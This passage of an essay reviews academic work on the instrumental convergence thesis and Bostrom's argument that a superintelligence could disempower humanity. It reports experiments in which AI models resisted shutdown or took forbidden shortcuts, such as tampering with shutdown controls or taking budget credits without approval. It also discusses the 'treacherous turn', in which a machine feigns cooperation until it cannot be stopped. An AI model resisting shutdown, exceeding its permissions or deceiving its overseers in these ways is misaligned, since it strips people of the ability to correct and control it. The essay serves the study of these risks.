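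He imagines an academic who will probably publish regularly. The academic's chance of tenure is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he publishes nothing. Given how likely he is to choose each course, his overall chance is about 91%. Against that baseline, publishing sporadically works against his goal because it lowers his chance to 75%, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

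Sharadin concludes that we should judge whether an action promotes a goal by comparing it with other actions. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with not publishing at all, but not compared with publishing regularly. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none. But this is dangerous only if a machine has to choose between the two, and people could prevent that by guaranteeing it a moderate amount, as a kind of basic income. Sharadin thinks the more worrying claim, that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes almost any goal, is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He argues that a rival account, on which actions promote a goal by making the world fit it better, doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

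An anonymous referee suggested that a very large proportion of the goals we can expect a superintelligence to have might require extreme resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to think so, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without our knowing the superintelligence's goals.

Bostrom's footnote about the 32 paperclips suggests a better reply. A machine that has bought the gum could use further resources to check that it is gum. This might make success very slightly more certain, and by Sharadin's own test any increase is enough to give the machine a reason to acquire those resources. The reply fails against his example because of the words "right now", since the moment would pass while the machine was making its million. But many goals have no deadline, and for those the machine does have a reason to acquire more, though perhaps a very weak one. Sharadin thinks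 such reasons will usually be extremely weak, and a small drawback or a competing goal could outweigh them. His argument therefore weakens the pursuit claim more than the usefulness claim.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity. It distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and the paper argues that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

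In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. There was no cake to eat on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had.

A critic on the online forum LessWrong answers with a simplified version of another of Southan, Ward and Semler's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button. The critic argues that she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They hold that keeping a goal is a special kind of means,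 because an agent that gives up a goal can fail to achieve it only once it no longer has that goal. The critic replies that people are irrational if they don't take the necessary means to their goal, whether or not they have failed to achieve it yet.

The critic seems to be right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue on the second day, whatever they themselves want by then. Another commenter puts the distinction in symbols. Let V₀ be the value that an agent's present goals give to a state of the world, Vₜ the value that its goals at a later time *t* would give, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent might try to maximise either of these sums:

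- Σ V₀(sₜ), in which it judges every future moment by its present goals
- Σ Vₜ(sₜ), in which it judges each moment by whatever goals it has then

An agent that maximises the V₀ sum has a reason to protect its goals, whereas one that maximises the Vₜ sum would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

Southan denies that the argument depends on any particular formula. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid abandoning it, so his view is compatible with the claim that keeping a goal is useful. Bostrom wrote that an agent has a "present instrumental reason" to prevent changes to its goals, which is a weaker claim than that rationality requires it to do so.

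Still, the objection shows that goal-content integrity doesn't follow just from the concept of having a goal. It also depends on the agent using its present goals to judge the future. Whether AI systems will do this is a question about which agents are likely to exist. The commenter who supplied the symbols thinks they plausibly will, partly because humans roughly do, and Southan agrees that this is plausible.

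### What current AI models do

Experiments can test the pursuit claim, at least for current AI systems. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to continue with the problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion about what to do.

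Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to reduce this kind of ambiguity. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model has to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down, and it can either request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it has to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall, and it could take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, which varied, among other things, whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether anyone was watching, and whether the official procedure worked. Each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

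The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the official procedure, so that a model could complete the task only by breaking the rules, made the most difference. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or 33 more runs out of 210. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

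These results fit Sharadin's point about comparing actions. The shortcut adds little to a model's chance of success while the official procedure is available, but once that procedure is blocked, a model can succeed only by taking the shortcut. Even then, the models did not take it in most runs.

The experiment can't test the usefulness claim, because the researchers deliberately made the shortcuts useful in all but one version. It also doesn't test convergence directly, which would require keeping the situation fixed, giving the models many different final goals, and seeing whether they used the same means. The low overall rate may also reflect what the models learned in training about following rules, much as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would have no such values, so the result is weak evidence about how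 it would behave.

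## Is the thesis true when made precise, and does it support the fear of catastrophe?

Decision theory makes it possible to reason about every goal a machine might have, while experiments can test only some of them. Gallow and Tarsney each work out which choices a rational agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to make. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, and Tarsney that there is some truth in it.

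### Gallow's random desires

Gallow calls his agent Sia. He calls each way things might turn out a world, and represents Sia's desires by giving each world a number that is higher the more she likes it. These numbers are random, subject to three conditions. First, we don't expect her to like any world more than any other. Second, each number is as likely to be a given distance above the average as the same distance below it. Third, we can't infer anything about how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes the rest. Gallow fixes which acts are available and how likely each one is to lead to each world, and assumes that Sia maximises expected utility.

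Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences, because every set of desires that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. For example, Sia is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone.

With three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to be Sia's favourite. Gallow proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance. Sia has a one-in-two chance of preferring a given act to any one rival. If she prefers it to some rivals, she probably likes it a good deal, so the chance that she also prefers it to the next is at least one in two. The minimum chance of being her favourite is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about 0.2% for ten.

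The even odds also mean that, in a one-off decision, no single act has more than a 50% chance of being Sia's favourite. Her favourite must be an act she prefers to every rival, and there is only a 50% chance that she prefers it to any particular one. Sia could still be likely to acquire resources if many of the available acts involve doing so, because their chances add up.

Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, which he proves on the further assumption that the numbers for all the worlds come from the same bell curve. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is the number for that world. If it could equally well lead to any of four worlds, its expected utility is the average of their four numbers, which is less likely to be extreme. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely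 to be the worst. Gallow doubts that this bias favours anything on Bostrom's list. For example, Sia can't foresee what she would choose with a better mind, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance.

The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Three worlds matter here:

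- she keeps her desires and gets *a*
- she keeps her desires and gets *b*
- she changes her desires and gets *a*

She will change her desires only if she likes the third world best. Gallow says she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the three numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, each world has a one-in-three chance of being her favourite, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This assumes she judges the future by her present desires, which instrumental rationality doesn't require if *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is right.

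The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one example, a game offers ten prizes, one each day, and ends as soon as Sia takes one. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, there is a 90% chance that she prefers a later prize and waits. But this bias can also favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the bias favours roulette.

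Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He says that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which random desires don't make Sia more likely than not to pursue them. This damages Bostrom's thesis less than Gallow's verdict of "mostly false" suggests, because Bostrom claimed only that the convergent values help in a wide range of situations, and Gallow doesn't estimate how common such decisions are.

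Jeremy Gillen raised a further difficulty in an exchange with Gallow on LessWrong. Given two complete plans of a million steps, only one of which begins by improving technology, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But nearly all the plans she might like best could still begin with that step, so we need to consider all the plans together to predict what she does first. Gallow thinks that two of the biases he identified conflict in such cases. An act that opens up more choices is the start of more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger, so his results leave the question about technology and resources open.

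### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney assumes less about the agent's goals. He gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and calls an agent random if its utilities come from a distribution that doesn't favour any outcome over another, doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he allows the utilities of different outcomes to be related.

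He then looks at the positions an agent could put itself in. Each position lets the agent choose from certain lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

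There are several ways to say that one range is wider than another. Tarsney examines four of them.

| Notion of power | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
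| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion isn't absolutely convergent because the agent's favourite lottery may be available in both positions, leaving it no reason to prefer either. With interiority, the agent can always improve on the best lottery in the weaker position by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Relabelling lets us compare positions that offer different things. For instance, a choice of tea or coffee gives someone more power, in the sense of permuted inclusion, than beer alone, but someone who wants beer will still choose beer. Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway.

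Tarsney uses these results to defend some of Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. If an agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then survival gives it every option that death does and usually more. Free information also takes no options away, since the agent can ignore it. Resources such as money and energy may increase power in the sense of interiority if they help with any goal at all, though Tarsney admits this is quite an idealisation.

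Tarsney also admits that real choices rarely fit the first two notions, because almost every option rules something out. He proves that no measure of power can both rank any two positions and be convergent, even weakly, for every distribution that meets his conditions.

His proof works for three or more outcomes, and three are enough to see why. Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

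An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 for the three outcomes, chooses A. It can use A to remove the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1, while B gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, chooses B, which gives 3/5. A gives it only 1/2 because it can remove only one of the two bad outcomes.

Some distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions produce almost only easily pleased agents, while others produce almost only agents that are hard to please. For any ranking of two options, there is a distribution under which a random agent is almost certain to choose the lower-ranked one.

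We can say more if we know more about the distribution. Suppose we rescale the utilities so that the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *x*. Then A is worth (1 + x)/2 and B is worth (3 + x)/5, so the agent chooses A whenever *x* is more than 1/3. If the three original utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the agent chooses A with probability 2/3. But we don't know how the agent came to have its goals, so we can't predict its choice.

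The problem is smaller when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so most such agents would want it unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very large downsides. If many agents of similar strength compete, as people do now, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. Bostrom likewise makes his strongest claims about a singleton.

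### Why they disagree about survival

In Tarsney's model, an agent that lives and does nothing can get the same outcomes as one that dies. Gallow doesn't allow this, because he lets his agent, Sia, care about the acts themselves. A world in which she dies is different from one in which she lives and does nothing, and she may prefer either one. To defend this, he imagines that Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi and has to decide whether to take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. He says we shouldn't assume that she wouldn't mind the interruption. But she has a reason to refuse if she wants to spend her time calculating, whereas if she wants as many digits as possible, she loses nothing by taking a break that gets her a better computer.

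Tarsney accepts that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to particular acts. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is natural to suppose the agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Weak and strict convergence might then still hold, though he doesn't prove this.

Their models are closer than they appear. Suppose dying leads to one world, and surviving lets Sia choose between three others. If she is equally likely to like any of the four best, Gallow's method gives a 75% chance that she chooses to survive. He gets even odds only when he compares two fixed acts or plans, but much of the value of surviving comes from being able to decide later what to do.

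### Are random goals a fair test?

Bostrom claims only that the convergent values would serve a wide range of final goals, and most randomly chosen desires would look nothing like the goals he discusses. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another. She might love a world with a million paperclips, hate one with a million and one, and love one with a million and two. A paperclip maximiser's desires are far more orderly. It likes every extra paperclip, so anything that helps it make more is useful. The convergent values could serve many orderly goals like this one and still show no advantage when we average over every possible set of desires.

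The goals of real machines will also depend on how people build and train them, a worry that Gallow sets aside. He takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that, without careful design, we should treat a machine's desires as a random draw, though the thesis is only about what is possible. Gallow accepts that this assumption is the place to object to his argument, and he asks his critics which distribution he should use instead. The question is reasonable, since the pursuit claim also needs a distribution over goals. Tarsney says he has given no argument that real goals will be close to random.

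Random goals are therefore a fair test of whether rationality alone makes agents converge, and rationality turns out to have only a small effect. But they are unsuitable for testing Bostrom's usefulness claim, and we can't use them to predict how the first superintelligence would behave unless people choose its goals at random.

### From convergence to catastrophe

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses the thesis in an argument about human extinction. He starts from the idea that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that it could become a singleton and shape the future alone. It need not share any human values. He thinks simple goals, such as calculating pi, are easier to build in, so the first superintelligence may well have such a goal unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

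The instrumental convergence thesis then implies that, in many situations, a machine with such a goal would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. People might be threats. They are also made of useful atoms and need local resources to survive. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct soon afterwards.

Bostrom calls this only "the outlines of an argument" for fearing that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome". Gallow quotes him as saying "the default outcome", which is stronger. If someone leaves a pan of milk on a hot stove, boiling over and burning are both plausible default outcomes, but neither is *the* default outcome. Gallow acknowledges that Bostrom hedges most of his claims. Bostrom says in the preface that he placed each qualifier "carefully and deliberately", so it seems fair to hold him to "a plausible"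 here.

Bostrom also acknowledges loose ends. The people building the machine might prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage, or give it goals whose fulfilment would be good for humanity. "Default" here describes what might happen without such efforts. It isn't a forecast that they will fail, although he expects them to be difficult.

Bostrom also uses convergence to explain why tests might not reveal the danger. An unfriendly machine that is still weak has good reason to cooperate, because people will then release it or let it grow stronger. It may therefore behave like a friendly one until nobody can stop it. He calls the moment it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". This is a good reason not to rely on good behaviour in tests, but not an additional reason to think the machine is unfriendly.

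Gallow thinks the three biases he finds support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. Sia might want to remove people because they could change her desires, but they might also help her get what she wants. Killing them might leave more to chance, since success would depend on how they responded. An act can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely overall.

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than the pursuit claim. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

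Some people argue for the catastrophic pursuit claim by saying that developers will probably build machines with goals that humans don't want. Thorstad replies that a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea would fit this description. The argument works only if machines care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or want something else so much that it outweighs this concern. He doubts that advanced systems will misunderstand their instructions so badly. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. His test is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would act, since a machine can understand a moral objection without caring about it.

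Thorstad also examines theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which show that if we rearrange an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, at least as many arrangements favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. Shutdown leaves an agent with no further options, so Turner and colleagues take this result as a reason to expect agents to resist shutdown. Thorstad answers that counting rearranged values is weak evidence about an agent that learned its values in training, just as it isn't mere luck that a man who helps an old lady across the street doesn't want to rob her.

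Thorstad is right that the pursuit claim doesn't imply the catastrophic one. But Bostrom's argument in chapter 8 requires only the first superintelligence to go that far, not a wide range of agents. He says it might because, if it had no rivals and could expand with very little effort, even a small benefit could justify taking more resources. This reason is much weaker if the machine also cares about people.

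Tarsney points out that the danger doesn't have to be likely for us to take it seriously. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power, he says, would be "more than enough to worry about", though he doesn't offer 50% as an estimate. He also doesn't assume that an agent that seeks power must take it from others. If friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But people and a superintelligence might want very different things, and if neither would give way, more power for one would mean less for the other, at least to some extent.

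Tarsney most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. To calculate that, someone would first need good reasons to think the agent is more likely to have some goals than others.
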